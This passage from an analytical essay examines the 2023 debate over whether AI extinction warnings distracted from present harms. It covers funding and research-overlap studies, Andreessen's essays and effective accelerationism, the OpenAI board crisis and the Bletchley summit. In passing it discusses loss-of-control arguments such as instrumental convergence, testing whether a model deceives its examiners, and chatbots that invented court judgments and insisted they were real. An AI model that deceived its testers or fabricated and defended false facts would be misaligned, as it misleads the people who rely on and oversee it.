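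Grunewald also found that Google searches for leading ethics critics and their organisations were generally about as common after the warnings as before, or more common. Grunewald then used a statistical model to estimate how other searches changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald controlled for general interest in AI but assumed that nothing else drove both kinds of search, while admitting that this was false. A Senate hearing on AI, for instance, could prompt people to look up both subjects.

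The grants are better evidence than the searches, but they show only that funding didn't collapse in the first few months. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of the August money before the letters came out. Interest in AI was also booming after ChatGPT, so funding for work on present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the extinction warnings.

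Critics have compared the totals instead. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, cites a 2023 LessWrong overview for the figure that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. That sum is far larger than DAIR's grants, which helps explain why ethics critics feel outspent, but it doesn't show that safety funding reduced theirs. A donor drawn to effective altruism might otherwise have paid for malaria nets rather than audits of welfare algorithms. To show displacement, critics would need to find funders who moved money from ethics to safety.

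A trade-off is more plausible inside a company, where both kinds of work may depend on the same budget. Müller and Spielkamp looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025. They saw substantial resources going to what they considered speculative scenarios and fewer research posts on AI's effects on society. They accepted the companies' work on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as justified, so their complaint was mainly about loss of control. But they published no count of the posts and had no earlier date for comparison, so the advertisements can't show that one kind of work was displacing the other.

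Even if no grants were redirected, research effort could also shift if people who would have studied discrimination chose to study rogue AI instead. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found little collaboration between the two fields. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations linked authors in the same category, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within the same category rose to 90.7%.

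The gap may be narrower than this suggests. About half of the authors in the network, 2,328 out of 4,564, had work that matched keywords from both fields, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as "mixed." Many researchers evidently touch on both subjects, even if they seldom write with specialists from the other side. The two fields were also almost equal in size, with 2,959 pure ethics papers and 2,874 pure safety papers. This offers some reassurance that safety has not crowded out ethics, but the study left out preprints, where much safety research first appears.

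In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's ideas. They gathered 3,555 papers, half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research, and used a language model to score how far each paper discussed the other field's positions and combined the two fields' concerns. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 only set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to combine them, and 32 openly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

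The scores are rough. Before disagreements were discussed, the researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's, and the researchers then changed some of theirs after reading the model's explanations. Still, the public quarrel of 2023 was clearly unlike ordinary work in either field, and most researchers ignored it.

This separation complicates the arguments on both sides of the distraction debate. If the fields have mostly different authors, safety research has probably not grown mainly by drawing established researchers away from ethics. It may still have attracted newcomers who would otherwise have gone into ethics, but neither study measured this. Safety advocates often say that work on one kind of risk helps with the other. That is possible, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found problems common to both, such as opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. But safety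 researchers who never read the ethics literature are unlikely to do much deliberately to help with the problems it covers.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues tested the logic of the distraction argument. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they were not disinterested, but they set out their reasoning clearly enough for a critic to check it. They reconstruct the argument with two premises:

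1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets tech executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

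Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction, since it could have both excited investors and alarmed safety advocates. Executives are also prominent in AI policy, but so are executives in most industries, and those in tobacco and energy were prominent while playing down the risks of their products. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who resist regulation can distract from present harms, but they don't think that talk of extinction gave those executives their influence.

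Their evidence on the other two effects is thinner. Against the idea that companies steer discussion towards the future, they point out that Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024. He was responding to public embarrassment, so his comment is little evidence of what Google tells legislators. On lawmaking, they cite President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. These examples show that politicians were still addressing present harms, but not how much time was diverted from them. The vetoed bill had already taken up legislators' time.

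Of the four effects, the one on investment has the weakest support, because the investment is so easily attributed to ChatGPT. The second premise is weaker still, since executives could dominate every hearing and investors could put large sums into AI without anyone at a civil rights agency doing less work on bias. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, and that concern about one risk may even raise interest in others. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudice from training data may help with present harms but do little about existential risk.

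But their reconstruction leaves out the critics' simplest point, which is that governments can take up only a few AI issues at once. A better version would add that extinction warnings won some of those places, and that present harms would otherwise have had them. The limit on what governments can take up is hard to deny. Bletchley gives some support to the claim that extinction warnings won places, since by Grunewald's count three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with matters close to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. That may justify the organisers' choice, but they still chose to give most of the roundtables on risks to these dangers. The claim that present harms would otherwise have had those places is doubtful, because without the warnings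 of 2023 the UK might have held no AI summit at all, which would not have helped efforts against discrimination.

Even if critics proved that last step, they would have shown only that talk of extinction took time from other subjects. That is a distraction only if extinction deserved the time less. For this reason, Grunewald concluded that the argument over distraction was unimportant and that the two sides should argue about the size of the risks. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible, ministers waste any time they spend on it. If it is anywhere near as high as Bengio fears, a government might reasonably let other problems wait, though the people those problems hurt would have good reason to object.

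### What governments put on their agendas

Critics can fairly reply that the surveys measure public worry, whereas the critics were competing for places on institutional agendas. A voter can rate bias and extinction as equally serious, but a minister hosting one summit has to decide what goes on the programme. A few officials and advisers may settle the matter among themselves, so an issue can lose its place without any voter changing their mind.

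Müller and Spielkamp give the example of Max Katz, an adviser placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022 by a fellowship programme that Open Philanthropy ran. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the chamber's work on AI policy, including a series of "Insight Forums" with outside experts. The example shows that a funder concerned with existential risk had access to an important office before the open letters appeared, but not what Katz advised or that the Senate dropped anything as a result. In 2023 members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections.

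Like Gebru and her co-authors in 2023, Müller and Spielkamp object to longtermist priorities. They add that the two sides cannot simply share the agenda, because one framework "is designed to override the other". This objection would be serious against a foundation that chose its grants by counting future lives, but it is much weaker against a government that wants to test whether AI models can help people make bioweapons.

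Better evidence would come from records of what institutions did. Summit programmes show how many hours each subject received. Staff lists could show whether officials who test frontier models came from teams that had worked on discrimination. Budgets would show whether a new safety institute received new money or money from another programme, and legislative records would show which bills lost committee time. A study would have to measure shares as well as totals, because spending on present harms can rise while its share falls. It would also need a comparison with governments that heard less about extinction, since AI was taking up more of everyone's time after ChatGPT.

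*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this question. It examined 684 US federal documents, including laws, proposed bills and executive orders, from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model scored each document on whether it mentioned each of 24 kinds of AI risk and whether it set out detailed measures against them. The documents most often dealt with the robustness and security of AI systems and with failures of governance. They rarely mentioned environmental harm, the devaluation of human effort, or dangers from several AI systems interacting.

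A simple contest between present and future harms would not produce this pattern. Ethics critics often raise environmental harm, and safety researchers worry about interacting AI systems, but Washington neglected both. The same documents also covered finance and healthcare less than national security, although a panel of 272 experts considered both sectors highly vulnerable to AI risks.

The study can't settle the question of displacement because Hung and colleagues counted all six years together. A fairer test, possible with the same collection, would compare documents from before and after March 2023. The researchers also left out most general laws, but a civil rights act may protect people from a biased algorithm without mentioning AI.

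Some legislators accepted the critics' argument but not their priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks in its account are cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, and they do not include biased algorithms or exploited workers. The article objects that neither apocalyptic fears nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do to people in the global South. So when extinction drops off an agenda, national security or policing may replace it, and the ethics critics may be no better off.

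## The accelerationist attack, June to December 2023

Accelerationists wanted governments to drop most of their concerns about AI, both about extinction and about the present harms that the ethics critics wanted them to focus on instead. On 6 June, a week after the extinction statement, the venture capital firm a16z published the accelerationists' best-known text of that summer, an essay by its co-founder, Marc Andreessen. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

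In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that human intelligence improves almost everything people care about and has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He says AI will add to that intelligence by giving every child a tutor and every scientist an assistant, so spreading it is a moral obligation. He then takes up five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, which means he dismisses the Bletchley agenda's concern about loss of control but shares its concern about misuse.

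### A tool with no goals

Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals have drives because they evolved through billions of years of struggle for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI therefore wants nothing and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

This is a good answer to films about murderous robots, since evolution gives us no reason to expect a computer to be aggressive. But the argument Häggström sets out requires only a system that picks actions because they advance some objective, even if the system is not alive and wants nothing in the human sense. A chess program protects its king without fearing death, because losing the king means losing the game. Instrumental convergence rests on the same logic, and Andreessen does not discuss it. His claim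 that people control AI also assumes the point in dispute. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, gives the small counterexample of chatbots that had invented court judgments and insisted they were real, though nobody had designed them to. Jacobs also notices that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but treats it as merely code when discussing its dangers.

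### Moral panic

Andreessen explains the warnings as a moral panic, like the earlier panics over electric light, cars, radio and the internet. He grants that some technologies have done harm and that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, but he complains that panic inflates the concern until nobody can think about it clearly.

His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions. Jacobs asks where the archive records the people who were right. The question is fair, because a collection of false alarms does not show how often alarms are false. Doctors who warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s were correct. No archive could include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. Past false alarms are still a reason to ask for evidence before believing the next alarm.

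Andreessen asks for that evidence too. He asks what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that we were entering a danger zone. This is his best challenge to safety advocates. Nobody can test a claim about extinction by waiting, but researchers can test the steps that lead to it, such as whether a model deceives its examiners or helps a novice make a weapon. Anyone who took Andreessen's question seriously had good reason to support the UK's testing institute and the risk thresholds that companies promised at Seoul.

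He also objects to the proposed remedies, which he says range from a ban on AI to airstrikes on data centres. The idea of airstrikes comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had written in *Time* that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. As Jacobs says, Yudkowsky is hardly a typical critic. Neither open letter of 2023 proposed anything similar.

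### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains who wants regulation using a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983, while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls joining a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it and that some companies feared he might succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it protects them from competitors.

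Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written 16 years later, states the theory more precisely, saying that a social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. Baptists justify the rule publicly and help to police it, while bootleggers supply money and political help. Bootleggers care most about the details, because they want a rule that limits competition and would not support one that actually stopped people drinking on Sundays.

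The table sets Andreessen's use of the theory beside three of Yandle's own cases.

| Rule | Baptists | Bootleggers | How the bootleggers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Sunday alcohol sales | Religious campaigners | Illegal sellers | Legal bars and shops close for the day |
| Costly scrubbers at all new coal-fired power plants, 1977 | Environmental groups | Producers of dirty coal in the eastern US | Cleaner western coal loses its advantage |
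| Logging limits to protect the spotted owl | Environmental groups | Timber firms with their own land | Public forests supply less timber, so prices rise |
| AI regulation, according to Andreessen | People who sincerely fear catastrophe | Chief executives of big AI firms | Start-ups and open-source developers face barriers |

Andreessen adds that the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He says reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but the big banks took over the process and are now much larger. The example is weaker than he suggests, because several of those banks had grown by absorbing failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed, and the industry fought many of its provisions. Still, a large bank can spread the cost of compliance more easily than a small one, which is the sort of effect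 Yandle looked for.

Yandle treats rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms as a warning sign, which offers a way to test the charge against particular AI proposals. A licence for large models, which Sam Altman had backed in the Senate, could easily work like that. The six-month pause would have had the opposite effect, because OpenAI's rivals could have used the time to catch up. So Andreessen was right to be suspicious of some proposals, but it does not follow that every proposal was a bid for a cartel. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng soon made a similar capture argument on behalf of open models.

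Andreessen goes beyond the theory when he says that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself, whereas a university pays its professors whether or not Congress acts. Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links to supposed paid critics and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. If a financial interest disqualifies critics, it also disqualifies Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a George Washington University review of the theory, applies it to deregulation as well. Investors can benefit from appeals to growth and to saving lives, as incumbents can from appeals to safety.

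The bootleggers and Baptists theory can help in deciding how to write a rule, but it can't be used to estimate the risk from AI. Sunday closing laws enriched bootleggers, but drinking could still ruin families. Andreessen concedes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the bootleggers may benefit even when the Baptists are right. He then offers two arguments on the merits, the category error and the lack of a test, before returning to motives and describing AI risk as an apocalypse cult whose members have whipped themselves into a frenzy. That might explain why somebody believes in a danger, but the belief could still be true.

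### The ethics critics as "thought police"

Andreessen's essay is just as harsh about the ethics critics. He summarises their position as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will", and lists the "AI ethicist" beside the "AI safety expert" among people paid to be doomers. He says that concern about social harms branched off from the original fear of killer AI and partly took over the movement, changing its name from "AI safety" to "AI alignment". This history is wrong. AI safety and AI ethics had separate origins, and "alignment" was the safety researchers' own word for making a system pursue its designers' intended goals.

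The mistake lets him treat the whole subject as a dispute about censorship. He accepts that every society bans some speech, including child pornography and incitement to violence. But he concludes from his experience with social media that once any system of restriction exists, officials and activists will keep demanding more restrictions. He argues that AI will eventually be the "control layer" for everything, so whoever decides what it may say will have enormous power.

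An ethics critic could share that last worry, since Gebru and her co-authors had also warned about concentrated power. The slippery-slope argument has some force against vague rules on what chatbots may say, but it doesn't apply to harms that have little to do with speech. Andreessen calls algorithmic bias the mathematical counterpart of hate speech, but correcting the healthcare algorithm that Brauner and Chan cited would not censor anyone.

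He answers the fear of job losses with the standard argument that machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. This is a good reply to the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. It is weaker if machines can also do the new jobs, because employers may then hire people only at wages below the cost of a machine. On inequality, he argues that the makers of a technology earn most by selling it to everyone. That explains why the technology spreads, but its owners can still become far richer than its users.

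### Misuse and the race with China

Misuse is the one fear about AI that Andreessen accepts. He argues that most of the bad things people might do with AI are already crimes, and that AI can also help defend against hackers, terrorists and disease. He says banning AI would be futile because the mathematics and code needed to build it are already everywhere.

The first answer assumes there will be time to catch the criminal, but an arrest does little good after somebody has released an engineered virus. The second could work if defences arrive quickly enough, but a government can hardly prepare them without knowing what new models can do. Andreessen wants governments to work with companies on "each area of potential risk", and testing frontier models would be an obvious place to start. He is right that it is futile to try to control models anyone can already download, but training a new frontier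 model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than code.

The last risk Andreessen discusses, which he calls the greatest, is that China will dominate AI and spread its use for authoritarian control. His remedy is to build as fast as possible: "We win, they lose." This argument could persuade a government that did not share his other views, because a minister who took loss of control seriously might still refuse to let a rival get ahead. Safety advocates replied that racing makes developers cut corners, and that it hardly matters who builds a system that nobody can control. There is also a tension in Andreessen's plan, because he wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, yet Chinese companies can download open models as easily as American ones can.

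### The manifesto

Andreessen returned to the subject on 16 October with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), a broader and angrier text. Fortune (2023) described it as a defence of infinite growth and a tirade against institutions and risk management. Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that has gone by twelve names, among them "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". A separate list of enemies includes stagnation, central planning and regulatory capture.

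Marc Andreessen treated "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as two names for one hostile campaign. This would have surprised researchers in the two fields, many of whom barely read each other's work. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described a different alignment, in which Andreessen and the people who wanted a pause both believed that AI would decide civilisation's fate, while a separate group, many of them academics, dismissed both as hype.

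The manifesto's most quoted line is that deaths which AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". People do die when a medicine is delayed, but Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, so a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. The delay would then save more lives than it lost if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 60 million divided by eight billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Andreessen could reply that a pause would not reduce the risk, or that there is no risk to reduce, but he would need an argument for either claim beyond calling delay murder.

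He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society. Even if this holds for AI, the figure is an average of the benefits of innovation and leaves out harm to bystanders. Nordhaus is best known for proposing a tax on carbon emissions, because markets do not charge polluters for the damage they do.

Some readers who liked technology thought the manifesto overreached. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that his case for AI's life-saving potential would have been powerful if he had stopped before listing enemies. Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, called himself a techno-optimist too, but one who thinks people have to work for a good future rather than declare it inevitable. Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and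 Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) described a faith that casts opponents of a "tiny self-elected elite" as enemies of progress. This resembles the cult charge that Andreessen had made in June, and neither charge settles much about the risk.

Andreessen also had access to lawmakers. Axios reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would host him as a star guest at his AI forum on 24 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. Andreessen's firm has not disowned the text. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it on the firm's podcast, which reran the episode on 1 January 2026.

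### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of "patron saints". The first two are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, anonymous X accounts whose owners had founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that plays on effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's announcement to a May 2022 tweet. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who is friendly to the movement, describes it as a cultural counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements".

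The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) claim to derive their position from physics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with energy flowing through it can rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. They trace the origin of life to this process and see the same tendency in intelligence, markets and civilisations, each of which extracts energy on a larger scale. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the physics, quotes their conclusion that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and smarter civilisations.

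Even if the physics is sound, the conclusion does not follow. A natural tendency is not necessarily good, since disease also spreads by natural processes. If the outcome were inevitable, it would not need a movement to promote it. Most importantly for the argument about extinction, the theory does not require the bigger and smarter civilisation to include people, so machines that replaced us and captured more energy would also fit it.

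The founders did not entirely deny this. Beff Jezos has argued that staying anchored to the human form is too restrictive. Andreessen, by contrast, insists in the manifesto that "all the machines work for us". Both positions led to the same policy in 2023, but Andreessen answers the safety advocates by denying that AI could displace humanity, while the e/acc founders were open to intelligence moving beyond it.

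In early December 2023, *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Pirate Wires (2023), a technology publication, angrily called this doxing. According to Fortune (2023), the movement held that the only justifiable course was to advance technology almost whatever the consequences. Fortune also reported Verdon's defence of billionaires, whose wealth he compared to "proof-of-stake voting", a system in which people who hold more of a cryptocurrency have more say in running it. The ethics critics had asked that migrants, workers and artists have a say, so the two camps disagreed about who should govern AI at least as much as about its risks.

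### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors were responsible for the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not for investors' returns. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and without a fuller explanation, many people attributed the dismissal to those ties.

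Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in *The Information* within days that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed the world's access to AI's benefits. Other details seemed to support this view. The board's choice of interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, had publicly favoured slowing AI down. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and claimed in their letter that the board had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Accelerationists concluded that people who feared AI had taken control of its leading company and nearly wrecked it, and so should not be trusted with a government.

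The evidence that the board fired Altman over safety is weak. Shear, who sympathised with safety concerns and had little reason to hide them as a motive, denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But that May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and had misinformed it about the company's safety processes. By her account, safety mattered because the directors could not oversee it, not because they wanted to stop the research.

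Even if Khosla was right about the motive, the affair would show that four directors had handled a dismissal badly, which is not evidence about the danger of AI. It also fitted Andreessen's theory poorly. The winner, Altman, had signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate to require licences for AI, so he looked very much like one of Andreessen's bootleggers.

Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson, writing in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies cannot govern themselves and need outside regulation. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. A company's voluntary promise not to build a dangerous model, such as the one OpenAI made at Seoul the same month, looks fragile too.

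## The Bletchley Park summit and its critics, November 2023

Most critics of the Bletchley summit wanted more regulation of AI, which Andreessen feared. They complained that the UK had invited the wrong people and focused on the wrong risks. Campaigners usually made these complaints together, but a government could address one and ignore the other. It could invite trade unionists to a summit about bioweapons, or discuss biased algorithms with only ministers and chief executives.

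### Sunak's reasons

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak defended the summit's choice of risks at the Royal Society on 26 October, in a speech published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of it. He quoted the extinction statement, then told people not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act, especially when the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

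The first part of this argument is close to Price's rule about improbable disasters and doesn't require anyone to trust the companies, but the appeal to developers' warnings does. Peta Masters, an academic quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. A commentator in UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) replied that people should take Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton at their word. Of the two, only Altman ran a company that might profit from the alarm.

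Sunak also said that the UK would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That is a fair question about models that nobody has built, but a poor reason to delay regulating systems that already help decide who gets a loan or a benefit payment.

The government had a separate reason for leaving bias, misinformation and job losses off the main agenda. The *AI Safety Summit introduction* said that existing international processes and each country's own policies could best deal with these risks, and that the government did not want to duplicate the work of bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, listed nine countries at Bletchley that belonged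 to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, including China, Kenya and Nigeria.

Frank's list supports the UK's case for a new forum, because an agreement on bioweapons that left out China would be obviously incomplete. But it also makes the government's division of labour look worse, because Kenya could discuss frontier risks at Bletchley but had no seat in several of the bodies that the UK was leaving to deal with bias. At home, the government had yet to respond to its own consultation on AI regulation.

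### The open letter of 30 October

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". Three groups coordinated the letter: the TUC, a federation of 48 British trade unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which defends digital rights. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International signed, as did Mozilla, which was also behind a statement on openness around the same time. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* lists international union federations among the signatories, including one with 191 million members. Those members had not voted on the letter, but the federations still had a better claim to speak for workers than most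 of the people attending the summit.

The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks from frontier systems. They objected that the corporations building those systems were seeking "to shape the rules". Meanwhile, they wrote, people were being fired by algorithm and profiled for loans by postcode, the police were using discredited prediction tools, and a handful of companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses.

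They asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm, both at the summit and in the work after it, but did not propose a particular law or regulator. They argued that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones. This is plausible for audits and legal liability, which can apply to any system, but less so for bioweapons, because a rule against firing workers by algorithm would not help anyone find out whether a chatbot can help make a virus.

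Abby Burke criticised the summit's "limited scope and invitees" in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*. She added that British public bodies were already making automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale.

While listing the good that AI could do in his speech, Sunak had mentioned "clamping down on benefit fraudsters". Damini Satija, who led Amnesty International's work on algorithms, replied that the UK's welfare ministry had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations when it tried such technology. Amnesty had also documented a discriminatory system for detecting child benefit fraud in the Netherlands. This was a strong objection to the government's decision to leave bias largely to domestic policy, because Sunak had presented a use of AI with a record of discrimination as a success without mentioning that record.

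### Who was invited

Matt Clifford, who helped lead the planning, said in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) that the summit would be small because Bletchley Park is small and the government wanted a focused discussion. About 150 representatives eventually came. A week before the letter, Byline Times (2023) complained that the government would not tell the public who they were. In Hüsch's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views for RUSI, the researcher Stephanie Hare called civil society "the ghost at the feast". She pointed out that the US Senate had included labour and rights groups in its first AI forum.

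The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) shows that Hare was only partly right. It lists 46 academic and civil-society bodies and 40 from industry. The 46 included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, so some of the best-known critics were invited, including two of the letter's signatories. At least six others fund or do work on catastrophic risk, among them the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Many of the rest were universities. The list does not include Amnesty, Liberty or any trade union.

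The companies did not dominate the summit by headcount, but the unions were right that no workers' organisation attended. Headcount is also a poor guide to influence. The main agreement of the second day, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), committed ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies to work together on testing the next generation of models. It included no civil-society organisation. Sunak then held a public conversation with Elon Musk, which did little to change the impression that the summit was for executives.

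Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, Acoba, the committee that advises on former ministers' new jobs, called him the "driving force" behind the summit. The appointment is weak evidence of his motives in 2023 because he took the job after leaving office, though critics who suspected regulatory capture may feel vindicated by it.

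The government answered complaints about access by saying it had consulted widely. Its *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) counts 24 events beforehand and reports that participants broadly agreed with the choice of frontier risks, but also raised discrimination, threats to jobs and the danger that complex rules would favour tech giants over small firms. Officials did not record how many people held each view, and several of the events were for investors or businesses, so the summary shows that ministers heard these concerns but not how common they were. Being consulted also gives people less influence than attending the summit. According to Frank, most of the civil-society groups in town for the summit gathered at the British Library instead.

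### Which risks they discussed

Inviting more critics did not settle the complaint about risks. On the first day, critics attending the summit published the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), urging governments to put regulation of well-established harms first instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned government leaders and AI executives about the power that a few companies had gained by accumulating data, computing power and money.

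Not every company liked the agenda. At an event covered in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which was invited to the summit, complained that talk of frontier risks narrowed attention to "a small basket of speculative risks" and neglected everyday ones. He was especially worried that competition would collapse. Stability AI was a smaller rival of the leading labs and had a commercial reason to object, but his complaint makes it hard to treat the industry as united in wanting public discussion of extinction. At the same event, Gina Neff of Cambridge predicted that the summit would not discuss who benefits from AI.

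In AlgorithmWatch's *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh made the fullest case for a different agenda. He accepted that governments should pay attention to national security risks, even speculative ones. But he argued that frontier risks already had rich and well-connected advocates, so the UK should have used its influence on behalf of people who had neither money nor access. He noted that technology companies spent €113 million lobbying the EU in a year, while one of the main funds for civil-society work on AI spends roughly €2 million annually.

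The comparison shows who can afford lobbyists, but not what the lobbyists asked for. Technology companies lobby on many subjects besides AI, and those opposed to strict rules had little reason to publicise catastrophic risk. Marsh's practical suggestions are stronger. He wanted governments to use the new testing agreements to help check systems that the EU's AI Act would class as high-risk, such as those used in welfare, and to examine their effects on workers and the environment. However, broadening the remit of the UK's new institute would not be enough to do this. A lab can hand over a chatbot for testing, but a welfare algorithm may belong to a ministry, and its effects depend on how officials use it.

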